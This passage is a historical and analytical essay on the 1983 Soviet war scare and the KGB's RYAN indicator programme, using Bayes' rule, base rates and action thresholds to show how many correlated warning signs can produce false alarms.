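Some scholars take a more cautious position between the believers and the sceptics. They accept that nobody has proved there was a scare among the leaders, but think the alert could have led to fighting anyway. The Israeli strategist Dmitry Adamsky and the British historian Len Scott both argue that Soviet anxiety was a response to real conditions, not simple paranoia. Adamsky names three Soviet weaknesses. The early-warning system was unreliable, the leaders had too little time to receive a warning and order a launch, and accurate American weapons threatened the command posts that would send the order. These weaknesses gave Soviet officers reason to take precautions even against an attack they thought unlikely.

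In that case, the danger came from military precautions. If American commanders had responded to the alert in East Germany and Poland by arming their own aircraft, which Perroots advised against, an accident or a mistaken report might have started an exchange that nobody in Moscow or Washington wanted. Soviet field commanders had no authority to use nuclear weapons on their own, though they may have been physically able to fire some types.

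This account fits the evidence better than the story of a Kremlin about to strike, and it does not depend on Gordievsky's telegram. But it describes only a possibility. Historians know of no collision, unauthorised order or pilot who misunderstood his instructions at the time, and they know little about the locks and procedures that controlled the bombs in Poland. One could also tell a similar story about almost any large Cold War alert. Even so, the sceptics' evidence about the Politburo does little to refute this account, because a mistake at an airfield was possible even if the leaders in Moscow were calm. Fritz Ermarth, the main author of the American estimate that played down the scare, wrote in 2003 that later historical work suggested his critics on the president's advisory board "had a point".

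The newest full account is *The Six Minute War* (2026) by Michael Dobbs, a former Moscow bureau chief of the *Washington Post*. The title alludes to Reagan's complaint in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". Dobbs tells the story in order, from the Korean airliner through Petrov's alarm and the arrival of the missiles to Able Archer. Lewis (2026) writes in *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of the book, that Dobbs briefly dismisses those who call the crisis a myth but does not otherwise argue with the sceptics.

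Lewis, who studies nuclear weapons at Stanford, admires the book and suspects that there was a scare, but only on the Soviet side. He thinks the Americans dismissed the signs as propaganda and became worried later and slowly. He therefore warns that a chronological narrative gives the events a clarity that none of the participants had. It can also suggest connections that the sources do not support. Nobody has shown that the September satellite alarm affected how anyone in Moscow saw the November exercise, but a reader who encounters the airliner, the alarm and the exercise within a few chapters naturally imagines the same frightened people experiencing all three.

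Dobbs argues that nuclear war could plausibly have begun only through accidental escalation. Lewis adds that it might begin with a panic in which even cautious leaders struggle to think clearly. The evidence from 1983 supports Dobbs's point better than Lewis's, because the leaders we know anything about do not seem to have panicked.

### If the sceptics are right

If Miles and Kramer are correct, no Soviet leader took Able Archer for an attack. The exercise did produce events that resembled the KGB's indicators, and the KGB may have told its stations about an American alert that never happened. But the false alarm would not have gone far, because Soviet officials had other evidence about what the signs meant. They had seen similar exercises every year, they could listen to NATO's nuclear circuits, and their East German allies had a spy in Brussels who could look for war preparations from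 the inside. This would make 1983 a less dramatic case but arguably a more useful one, because it would show what kind of evidence can stop an alarm.

If the sceptics are right, Western writers also over-read the evidence, years later. Soviet aircraft went on alert, Ustinov complained and officers in Moscow worked late. Western writers took these facts as signs that the Kremlin expected a nuclear attack, though each could have occurred without that belief. They inferred Soviet fear much as the KGB inferred American intentions. Miles notes that there are so few nuclear crises to study that a mistake about one distorts the general picture. Including 1983 in a count of near-wars, for example, raises the estimate of how often they happen.

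Even if Soviet leaders did not expect an attack in 1983, leaders can still talk themselves into expecting a nuclear attack. Lewis compares 1983 with the autumn of 2022, when the Biden administration feared that Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and some officials reportedly put the odds at 50–50. In this case, the leaders' fear is not disputed. Russia did not use the weapons, and some American officials concluded that deterrence had worked. Lewis asks whether Russia had ever been on the verge of using them or whether Washington had simply panicked. The peaceful outcome does not settle the question, because one would expect it either way.

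## Why did RYAN tend to report danger?

RYAN ran for about ten years, during which nobody in the West prepared the attack it was meant to detect. KGB officers still reported possible signs of one, month after month. Most of the events they reported seem to have really happened. The problem was what the KGB asked its officers to look for and what it did with their answers.

### A search for preparations

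In the speech published by the National Security Archive, Yuri Andropov told his officers not to miss the enemy's preparations, as if there were certain to be some. The KGB's February 1983 telegram to London likewise set a permanent assignment "to uncover NATO preparations". Officers could report how far the preparations had gone, but Moscow hadn't asked them whether there were any.

Every warning service has to start from a feared event, and an officer looking for preparations can still honestly report finding none. The KGB's starting point did more harm when its officers interpreted ambiguous facts. Both the KGB and the Stasi had agents at NATO headquarters and knew the alliance's alert procedures in detail. NATO had designed its "crisis management" system to detect a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defence. According to Schaefer and colleagues, this did not reassure the two services,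 which declared that the system could also support an attack. This is true of almost any defensive measure, so hardly any fact about NATO could have reassured them.

Some senior officials did not share the KGB's assumption. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said he thought the Americans "wouldn't dare to use nuclear missiles" without enough reason, and that their main allies were also against a first strike. The East German security minister, Erich Mielke, repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war might begin, such as a crisis in central Europe that got out of hand, but the Soviets ignored him. A KGB general later explained that they had chosen to deal with the most dangerous possibility first. Meanwhile, officers had to file whatever they saw under a single kind of war.

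### No signs of peace

In its 1984 catalogue, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in English, the KGB asked for signs of "immediate preparations for a nuclear missile attack" in the heading for each area. It did not ask for signs that an attack was less likely. An officer could have reported that an expected step had not been taken, but the surviving monthly reports rarely include such observations.

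The treaty of December 1987 shows the effect of this omission. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles, including the Pershing II, which had frightened Soviet planners more than any other weapon. This was strong evidence against an American plan to strike first. Yet that month's KGB report, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987), mentions the treaty mainly as a cause of Western consultations. The KGB also listed American arms factories' preparations for Soviet inspectors. Two months later it noted that NATO's intelligence services were preparing to check whether Moscow complied with the treaty.

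Jeremy Azrael, a RAND Corporation analyst whom Fischer cites, considered whether Soviet leaders had ordered RYAN to silence alarmists in their own high command. A huge search that found no American war preparations would have proved the alarmists wrong. Azrael thought it more likely that the leaders were really worried. In any case, the plan would have failed, because officers with a list of warning indicators would always have found something to report.

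### Reports that nobody had to believe

Oleg Gordievsky called RYAN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". He said headquarters required even sceptical officers to send alarming reports, then became "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more". PFIAB also described a "self-reinforcing cycle".

It made some sense to keep judgement out of the stations, because an officer in London saw only a small part of the picture, and something that looked trivial there might have mattered alongside reports from Washington and Bonn. He also had a personal reason to send everything, since he would be blamed for leaving out a sign if an attack followed, but not for including one if nothing happened. The arrangement could work only if somebody in Moscow knew how little weight the officers gave their own reports. Otherwise, reports from ten officers who each thought their own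 insignificant would look like ten separate reasons to worry. In 1983 the KGB had not yet created the division meant to weigh the reports.

Gordievsky is the main witness for this circle, and PFIAB relied partly on him. He later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take RYAN seriously, which Miles cites as evidence that it mattered little. But the circle Gordievsky described depends on officers reporting signs of a threat they do not believe in. Their disbelief would have made RYAN harmless only if the people who read the reports had shared it, and Andropov probably did not.

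The reports also continued out of routine. Of ten monthly reports from 1986 to 1989, six follow the catalogue's five areas, and all six include something for every area. In a quiet month, the compilers included whatever they had. The KGB began its January 1987 report with President Reagan's hospital stay, noting that he had not handed over his authority and that a government telephone line had been installed.

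### The price of British blood

The February 1983 telegram told officers in London to find out how much blood the blood banks held. They were also to report increases in purchases of blood and in its price, according to E-International Relations' *Did Oleg Gordievsky's Espionage Hasten the End of the Cold War?*, which cites the documents Gordievsky published with Christopher Andrew. There was some sense in this, because a nuclear war would leave vast numbers of wounded people needing transfusions, and a government planning one might build up its stocks.

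British blood donors are unpaid, so the price of blood could not have risen even on the eve of a war. A KGB officer who watched it would have missed a real attack. An officer who watched the quantity of blood donated would have seen the indicator repeatedly in peacetime, because Britain holds regular donation campaigns. The KGB could have learned about both problems by asking any British donor.

The blood-bank instruction comes from the part of the telegram published only in English, but there is good independent support for it. Blood drives also appear in the 1984 catalogue, which survived through the Stasi, and the monthly reports show that the KGB went on collecting this information for years:

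- In August 1986 the KGB noted an American register of bone-marrow donors, and new blood containers that gave better protection against radiation.
- In September 1986 the KGB noted that about 5 per cent of American blood reserves were infected with hepatitis and would have to be destroyed, and that the United States had bought large amounts of blood in the Netherlands.
- In December 1987 it recorded donation campaigns in West Germany, Turkey and Belgium.
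- In February 1988 the KGB recorded that members of the Turkish parliament had given blood on a "Day of the Blood Donor", and that supplies were growing in Britain and France.

The American purchase was exactly the kind of event the KGB had told its officers to look for, but a virus had prompted it. Only the radiation-proof containers had an obvious connection with nuclear war, and a cautious hospital service might want those too.

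Mundane signs are sometimes useful. Jones mentions a claim from US Army security training that an observer could have predicted the start of the 1991 war against Iraq by counting pizza deliveries to the Pentagon. Pizza orders rise within hours when staff work late, whereas blood stocks rise and fall over weeks for medical reasons. But Pentagon staff work late in every crisis, so the KGB could not have identified the crisis from even an accurate count of deliveries.

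### What Moscow itself had done

In 1968 the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia to crush the Prague Spring reform movement. Miles gives this as an example of how Soviet war plans often used exercises to hide mobilisation. During 1980 and 1981 Soviet ground forces also exercised on both sides of the Polish border. Fischer explains that they did so partly to intimidate the Polish opposition and partly to rehearse an intervention, which Moscow called off when the Polish government declared martial law.

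Soviet officers had good reason to know that an exercise could disguise an attack, since their own government had used exercises as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The KGB's warning that an attack might come under the guise of manoeuvres was consistent with that history. But the invasion was little evidence of how often exercises hid attacks, and NATO had held its autumn exercises year after year without attacking anyone. Gordievsky and Andrew claim that the Soviet habit of using exercises as cover shaped fears about Able Archer in particular. Miles repeats the claim but qualifies it with "allegedly".

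Other entries on the lists suggest the same thinking. In his part of the commentary on the Stasi files, Fischer argues that some indicators, such as the stockpiling of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle, were a "mirror-image" of how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war. The Stasi told its officers to watch for prominent Westerners suddenly moving into specially equipped secure accommodation, and East Germany was itself building bunkers for its leaders and practising their evacuation. Fischer thinks the whole scheme belonged to the age before nuclear weapons, when states needed weeks to mobilise, and suggests that the KGB's research institute may have been "dusting off old lessons" from the German invasion of 1941.

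This kind of guesswork can miss a real attack as well as produce false alarms. If NATO had planned a first strike with the forces it already kept on alert, it would not have needed to slaughter cattle, so watching for that sign would not have revealed the attack.

### When precautions look like preparations

Fear can also create the signs that seem to justify it. Suppose one government becomes worried and tightens security at its air bases. Its rival sees the extra guards, which are on its list of indicators, but doesn't see the worry behind them. The rival recalls its officers from leave, and the first government sees this and loads its aircraft. This can happen even if both governments observe everything correctly and neither wants a war.

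The monthly reports contain several parts of such a loop. In September 1986 the KGB recorded that NATO countries were discussing a joint system to warn of surprise attack, because they had no precise way to share intelligence about indicators. In February 1988 it recorded that the West German defence minister had ordered army intelligence to provide early warning of a surprise strike. Mielke had given the Stasi much the same order three years earlier. Each side was watching for an attack, and the KGB included the West's warning efforts in its reports on Western preparations for an attack. Jones cites a partly declassified document describing a similar American project, in which the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were drawing up a list of indicators for CIA station chiefs.

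RYAN could have helped produce one of its own indicators. In February 1983 the KGB told the heads of its stations to assign their entire operational staff to RYAN, recruit new agents and put selected targets under surveillance. Any competent counter-intelligence service would have responded by following Soviet diplomats more closely, and the KGB's catalogue of indicators included tighter travel restrictions on Warsaw Pact diplomats. In October 1986 the KGB reported that American surveillance of Warsaw Pact embassy staff had intensified, and blamed an "espionage hysteria" stirred up by the Reagan administration. RYAN was probably at most a small part of the cause, because the FBI had other reasons to be vigilant. In 1985 it had arrested John Walker, a former sailor who had been giving the KGB naval cipher material since 1967.

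The bunkers are a clearer example of fear leading to visible war preparations. According to Fischer, East Germany responded to the war scare in 1983 by building five dispersed command centres. A Western analyst who knew about the centres but not about the scare could reasonably have asked why East German leaders expected to need shelter, just as the KGB was asking about Western ministers.

The loop, in which each side's precautions grow in response to the other's, is a well-documented risk, but none of these cases completed it. The Soviet air alert in November 1983 might have started such a loop, but General Perroots advised against an American alert in reply.

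### What Shapkin and Wolf doubted

The people who ran RYAN knew it had weaknesses. In August 1984, General Shapkin advised the Stasi to keep only indispensable indicators and not be deceived by their number. Jones concludes from this that the two services were "clearly" worried that a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first. That worry does not appear in Wolf's note of the meeting, and Shapkin's reason for wanting a shorter list suggests that he was at least as worried about missing an attack. Jones also quotes Shapkin's demand for "clear-headedness" as a call for caution, but in the note it refers to training staff for the new division.

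Shapkin did recognize that many indicators do not necessarily amount to a warning. His advice seems to have had little effect on the lists. After the meeting the Stasi resolved to pay attention to "limiting the length" of its catalogue, but by 1986 it had 292 indicators.

Markus Wolf wrote in his 1997 memoirs that "like most intelligent people" he had found the work "a burdensome waste of time". This was easy to say by then, and Fischer suspects that Wolf expected the Stasi's records never to come to light. Wolf's own note from 1984 shows no doubt and expresses "full agreement" with the KGB's suggestions. He may have expressed his scepticism through delay, since the Stasi took more than a year after Mielke's order to organise a situation centre. But he did build it, and he put his West German agents at Moscow's disposal. He wrote that the orders were not "open to discussion". If he was privately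 sceptical at the time, it did not stop any reports.

### What the KGB concluded from its reports

Twenty of the KGB's monthly reports are known to survive, from August 1986 to April 1989, in German translations made for the Stasi. The ten in the table span that period. The KGB did not conclude in any of them that an attack was near.

| KGB report for | Some of the events listed | The KGB's own assessment |
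|---|---|---|
| August 1986 | Bone-marrow register; shelters in Austrian cellars | No overall judgement; unusual political activity mostly a response to Soviet peace proposals |
| September 1986 | Infected blood; evacuation drills near Canadian nuclear plants | No overall judgement; American carriers in Autumn Forge "worrisome" |
| October 1986 | Drinking-water reserves near Munich; closer watch on diplomats | No overall judgement |
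| December 1986 | West German police on higher readiness over Christmas; limits on copying secret papers at the Pentagon | No overall judgement; military training eased after 18 December |
| January 1987 | Reagan in hospital; emergency office in New York working around the clock | Normal for winter |
| August 1987 | Record Reforger airlift; embassies preparing to destroy papers | "Comparable to indicators", but linked to the Persian Gulf crisis and exercises |
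| September 1987 | More than 150,000 troops exercising in West Germany; plans for wartime food supplies | Exercises destabilising; danger of American force in the Gulf |
| December 1987 | Blood drives; six readiness checks of Pershing II units | Cause for "heightened attention", then a decline |
| February 1988 | Blood drives; winter manoeuvres | "Regular checks" of readiness; some exercises worrying |
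| April 1989 | Emergency instructions for American tax officials; air exercises | No overall judgement; exercises "as planned" |

The August 1987 report is the best test of whether anyone was using judgement, because several serious indicators appeared at once. NATO's situation room had switched to emergency duty. American embassies in the Middle East had orders to prepare to destroy secret papers if the crisis worsened. The Reforger exercise was bringing about 35,000 soldiers to Europe, more than twice as many as in 1983, which the KGB called unprecedented since the war. Yet KGB analysts attributed the activity to tension in the Persian Gulf and the autumn exercises. They urged caution about the Gulf and the concentration of troops, but did not warn of an imminent nuclear strike.

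They had also begun to compare events with what was usual, describing activity as untypical "for this time of the year" or more intense than in the same month a year before. In January 1987 they noticed that cold weather had reduced NATO's readiness. None of the ten reports contains a score or a count of indicators. According to Jones, the KGB also reported on Able Archer 87 as an exercise in which NATO "simulated" the move from peace to war.

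Human judgement did filter the list by then, though unevenly. The analysts applied it more to their conclusions than to their choice of material, since they still included the infected blood and the Christmas police patrols. Half of the reports gave no overall verdict. Because these are summaries prepared in Moscow, they do not show what individual officers sent in or how much headquarters had already discarded.

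The later reports can't be used to establish what happened in 1983. The earliest of them dates from almost three years after Able Archer, when the KGB had a special division for the work and Mikhail Gorbachev was negotiating with Reagan. Analysts who expect a treaty will more readily look for an innocent explanation of a troop movement than analysts whose leader has just declared that all illusions about American policy are gone. The later reports may be calm as much because the mood had changed as because the methods had improved.

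## How likely is an attack when many indicators appear at once?

By 1987 the KGB's analysts had begun to ask whether an event was unusual for the time of year. A more exact question is how many times more likely the event would be if an attack were coming than if it were not, which is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the base rate, meaning how often anyone prepares an attack at all. Nobody has measured these quantities for 1983, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

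### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1 in 4, for example, means odds of 1 to 3. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

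CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick explained the rule to his colleagues with poker chips in *A Theorem for Prediction*. One box holds 60 red chips for every 40 blue, and another holds the reverse. A gambler has one of the boxes but doesn't know which, so the odds start even. A red chip is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, times as probable from the mostly red box, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After he draws 12 red and 8 blue chips, returning each one before the next draw, the odds are about 5 to 1 that he has the mostly red box. Each draw changes the odds only a little, but the changes accumulate because the draws are independent.

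In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick considered troop movements. If an analyst thinks a deployment to the border is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, news of a deployment doubles the odds of war. But if the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now only 2 to 1,000, so an attack is still very unlikely even though the deployment is real evidence for it.

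### Ten indicators and one exercise

Suppose an enemy is preparing an attack in 1 week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years. Ten indicators appear in the same week, each three times as likely if an attack is coming. Suppose also that they are independent, so that, whether or not an attack is coming, the appearance of one doesn't make the others any more likely. The analyst can then multiply all ten ratios:

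- prior odds: 1 to 9,999
- combined likelihood ratio: 3¹⁰ = 59,049
- posterior odds: 59,049 to 9,999, or about 5.9 to 1
- probability of an attack: about 86 per cent

Now suppose that a single military exercise caused all ten indicators. Once the analyst knows about the exercise, the indicators add no further evidence, and all that matters is how much more likely the exercise is before an attack than when no attack is coming. If it is three times as likely, the combined ratio is 3, the odds are 3 to 9,999, and the probability of an attack is about 0.03 per cent. The probability in the first case is nearly 3,000 times greater, even though the ten reports are the same.

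Even a ratio of 3 may be too high for an exercise that takes place every autumn, since it would have happened anyway. The KGB feared that an attacker would use a genuine exercise as cover. That possibility is a fair reason to put the ratio above 1, but not to apply it ten times.

The ten signs of NATO "nuclear consultations" in the KGB's 1984 catalogue closely resemble this example. They are steps in one procedure, from round-the-clock work in national situation rooms to headquarters receiving a request to use nuclear weapons. If NATO rehearsed the whole procedure, all ten could appear within days.

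Most real cases fall between the two extremes. If the ten indicators had five separate causes, each with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, and the probability of an attack would be about 2.4 per cent. In autumn 1983 the Beirut bombing, the invasion of Grenada and NATO's exercises were separate causes, but a bombing by a third party is hardly more likely when NATO is about to attack, so its ratio would be close to 1.

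Reports can also depend on one another because they come from the same source. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018), a mathematical model of the decision to issue a warning, treats dependent sources as one. In 1967, when the CIA tested Bayes' rule on the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Zlotnick and his colleagues similarly combined several reports of the same event into one item. They also combined items so closely related that giving each its own ratio would be "double counting".

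Before 1962, agents and refugees made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs confirmed none of them. If an analyst had given each report a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 in favor of missiles and multiplied the ratios together, the result would have been about 190 million.

In the test, the analysts set the starting odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles being in Cuba. The odds fell to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October, shortly before an American spy plane photographed the missiles. The method therefore did not dismiss all the evidence. But the people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew the missiles had been there, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside when judging how strong a report would have seemed at the time.

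### What else could explain the signs?

A likelihood ratio depends on what the analyst thinks is happening if no attack is coming. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that has been threatening a small neighbour and starts to move troops to the border. The movement is strong evidence of an invasion if the alternative is ordinary peace. But after the threats, the more obvious alternative may be that the large country is trying to frighten its neighbour into giving way, and it would move troops for that purpose too. The ratio is then about 1, and the news barely changes the odds of an invasion.

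A Soviet analyst who compared preparations for a nuclear attack only with a quiet week in peacetime would have over-read almost everything in November 1983. Most of the same events were unremarkable for a tense year in which NATO was holding its usual exercises. But this reasoning can also lead analysts to dismiss signs of a real attack, and large countries do sometimes invade. Zlotnick observed that experienced analysts remembered with regret evidence that had been ambiguous at the time and looked decisive later.

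People can also make too little of evidence. In experiments at the University of Michigan, subjects read about a series of events and judged how much more likely each was before a war. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of only 2 to 1. Zlotnick saw this as excessive caution, and in the poker-chip experiments it plainly was. But someone who suspects that several real-world events have the same cause should give lower odds than simple multiplication implies. The KGB removed some of that caution by making its officers report signs they did not believe in.

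### A list of 292 indicators

An intelligence service that watches for enough indicators will usually see some of them. The Stasi's list had 292 in 1986. Suppose that each has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary week, and that they are independent. About six would then appear in an average week, and ten or more would appear in about 7 per cent of weeks, or three to four times a year. RYAN ran for about ten years, so about 36 such weeks would be expected even if nobody was planning an attack.

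The probability of 86 per cent would be correct for these weeks only if the list had ten indicators and all ten appeared. On a list of 292, another 282 did not appear, and each absence is slight evidence against an attack. If every indicator is three times as likely before an attack, its chance of appearing in a given week rises from 2 to 6 per cent, and its chance of staying absent falls from 98 to 94 per cent. The ratio for one absence is therefore 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.96, and 282 such ratios multiply to about 0.000008. Multiplying that by 59,049, the combined ratio for the ten indicators that appeared, gives about 0.47. A week in which ten indicators appeared would therefore make an attack about half as likely as it had seemed before.

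Before a real attack, 17 or 18 of the signs on this list should appear, and an attack becomes more likely than not at 19. By chance, 19 would appear in only about one ordinary week in 100,000. But that figure again assumes the indicators are independent, and one large exercise could set off 19 of them every autumn. The monthly RYAN reports rarely mentioned expected signs that had failed to appear, so their readers could not have made this calculation even roughly.

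### Signals and noise

The best-known study of the opposite failure is *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter. The United States could read secret Japanese codes and had many warnings before the attack of December 1941, yet it was unprepared. Wohlstetter used "signals" for the signs that pointed to the real danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory ones. Other warnings had concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. After an attack, she wrote in a passage quoted by History News Network, it is much simpler "to sort out the relevant from the irrelevant signals".

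In Bayes' rule, noise is evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1, and hindsight makes some ratios look larger than anyone could have known at the time. Investigators could go back and find the signals after Pearl Harbor, but no attack came in November 1983, so the KGB could not use hindsight to separate signals from noise. An officer who had reported a meaningless sign would never discover that it was meaningless.

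The absence of a signal can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstructed what American analysts might have inferred about the Japanese aircraft carriers, whose radios the Americans last heard on 26 November 1941. Listening stations reported "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which readers could easily take to mean that the carriers were in port. Using American beliefs from the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of hearing nothing in a given half-day at 80 per cent if the carriers were at home and 20 per cent if they were near the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where radio traffic was usually heavy. Silence was therefore four times as likely at home as near those islands. But the chance was also 80 per cent for carriers crossing the open ocean, so silence did not help analysts tell whether the fleet was in port or on its way to Hawaii.

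In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" more than a shortage of signals for the surprise at Pearl Harbor. An analyst who has never considered an attack on Hawaii in effect gives it prior odds of zero, and the odds stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio they are multiplied by. The founders of RYAN avoided that mistake with nuclear attack, but in doing so they considered little else.

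Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that better organisation could not prevent both mistakes, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and many sources of error are dilemmas that no agency can cure. He called worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous explanation, either impractical or a mixed blessing because it creates new problems. RYAN was a remedy of this type. Even if Betts is right, some warning systems are better than others. An indicator with a ratio of 50 is better than one with a ratio of 2, whatever leaders do with it.

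### When is it worth acting?

A probability alone does not tell a government what to do. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability of danger. If the government acts, it wastes *F* when there is no danger, an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

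*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a false alarm does as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a precaution does a hundredth as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. With five separate causes behind the ten indicators, the probability of an attack was 2.4 per cent, which is high enough to justify the precaution but far too low to justify preemption. If one exercise caused all ten, the probability was 0.03 per cent, which is too low to justify even the precaution, though it might justify another look at the evidence.

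Even 50 per cent is too low a threshold for a nuclear first strike. In the formula, *M* is only the loss that acting would prevent, and a preemptive strike would not prevent all the damage from an attack, because the enemy's surviving submarines could still fire. If preemption would start a war as destructive as the feared attack but would avert only half of the attack's damage, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

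A response that does little harm can be justified even when the probability of attack is extremely low. In their reconstruction of Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an alert in Hawaii would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as an unwarned attack. Their model recommended an alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the calculated probability was still too small to be visible on their graph. Even on 6 December, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack within a week was only 2.5 per cent. They acknowledge that they based the harm values on their own sense of history and that the result depends heavily on the value assumed for a missed attack. The example doesn't prove that American commanders blundered by their own standards.

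The threshold also explains why a good record of predictions can be worthless. Betts quotes a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96 per cent of the time and missed both world wars. Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued against judging warnings by their accuracy alone, without regard to the policies they serve. Since a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, a service needs to know how much harm each error would do before it can choose a sensible balance. Chan also distrusted scholars' explanations of warning failures after the fact. Studies that begin with a surprise attack collect the signs that preceded it, and can easily neglect how often the same signs appeared when no attack followed.

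People inside one government may disagree about which error is worse. According to a 1979 study for the US Office of Naval Research, excerpted in *New Global Disclosure Release Analyzes Intelligence Failures* (Stech, 2000), intelligence agencies most fear missing an attack, while the politicians who read their warnings most fear a false alarm. The agencies therefore send many warnings, and the politicians dismiss them as hedging. This is wasteful, but it gives some protection against over-reading. RYAN probably had less of this protection because Yuri Andropov had ordered the search himself and feared a missed attack as much as any KGB officer.

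A false alarm can also contribute to a later miss. The Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Betts writes that David Elazar, the chief of staff, had been wrong in May and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when he was right. Any estimate of *F* should include this loss of credibility. Some apparent false alarms are successes, though, because an attacker who sees the defender prepare may call off the attack.

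Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that it is dangerous to base military plans on waiting until there is no doubt, as some planners would prefer. Waiting until an attack is 99 per cent likely makes sense only if a false alarm does 99 times as much harm as a miss. That might be true of some nuclear decisions, but clearly not of a decision to put more ships to sea.

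### If the precaution alarms the other side

A precaution that costs little money can still lead to serious losses if the other side sees it. Suppose a missed attack causes a loss of 100 units and a precaution causes a loss of 1, but the precaution also has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a war as damaging as the missed attack. The expected loss from a false alarm is then 1 + (0.01 × 100), or 2 units, and the threshold for taking the precaution doubles to about a 2 per cent chance of attack. If the chance of provoking war is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 11 units and the threshold is about 10 per cent. If the chance of attack is 2.4 per cent, a risk of provocation of only about 1.4 per cent is enough to make the precaution a mistake.

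Keeping more officers on watch indoors carries almost no risk of alarming the other side. Arming aircraft where the other side can photograph them carries more, which was General Perroots's worry about an American alert in 1983. A visible precaution might also deter a real attacker, so it could make an attack more or less likely.

A government's own alert also complicates the evidence that follows it. Zlotnick distinguished evidence that reflects an adversary's policy from evidence that may change it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically would have raised the odds that missiles were coming, because such warnings were more likely if they were. But Kennedy hoped the warnings would lower those odds. An alert can likewise both reflect the adversary's policy and change its behavior. If the other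 side loads its bombers in response, it would probably have done so whether or not it had planned to attack, so the loaded bombers have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and are little new evidence of an attack.

### The unknown base rate

Nobody knows how often one nuclear power prepares to attack another, so the figure of 1 week in 10,000 is invented. The probability of an attack can depend heavily on this figure. The table shows that probability for three base rates, after the same ten indicators, each with a ratio of 3.

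| Causes of the ten indicators | Combined ratio | Base rate 1 in 1,000 weeks | Base rate 1 in 10,000 weeks | Base rate 1 in 100,000 weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten separate causes | 59,049 | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| Five separate causes | 243 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| One exercise | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

History narrows the range a little. From the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949 to November 1983, almost 1,800 weeks passed without an American nuclear attack. If the chance of an attack had been a steady 1 in 600 per week, the probability of none in that time would have been only about 5 per cent. But the chance was surely not steady, and a Soviet planner could reasonably have thought 1983 far more dangerous than the average year. We also cannot use this record to distinguish a weekly chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

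Zlotnick ran into the same problem in the Cuban test. Once he had combined the related reports, so few items remained that the starting odds could largely determine the result. He suggested that an analyst in this position might say only how far the evidence had shifted the odds since a given date. That statement doesn't depend on the starting odds, so planners who disagree about them can still agree that one exercise has at most tripled the odds, and that multiplying them by 59,049 would be wrong.

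The likelihood ratios are guesses too, but the denominator of each is easier to check, because an intelligence service can count how often a sign appears in weeks without an attack. It can also run the calculation backwards to find the prior belief that would justify a response. With a likelihood ratio of 3 and a threshold of 50 per cent, a Soviet leader could have justified preemption only if he had thought, before the exercise began, that the chance of an American attack that week was at least one in four.

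## What reduces false alarms without missing a real attack?

An intelligence service can choose which signs to watch and how to weigh them, though it cannot change how often nuclear powers attack one another. The government it watches can also help by making its exercises look less like preparations for war.

### Why Grabo would not count indicators

Cynthia Grabo, the analyst who wrote the American textbook on warning, helped compile indicator lists and thought them useful, mostly for what the compilers learned while making them. Compilers drew on general logic, the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Grabo preferred crises that had ended in war, because the preparations had undoubtedly been real. American agencies refined their lists after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The KGB had no comparable case to learn from, since the United States had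 never attacked another nuclear power.

But she insisted that the "mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning". Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the actions on a long list, and collectors see only some of those, so a low count is not reassuring. A high count can also mislead, because some facts matter far more than others. She compared the list to testimony in court, where a jury may acquit after hearing many witnesses or convict on the word of a few.

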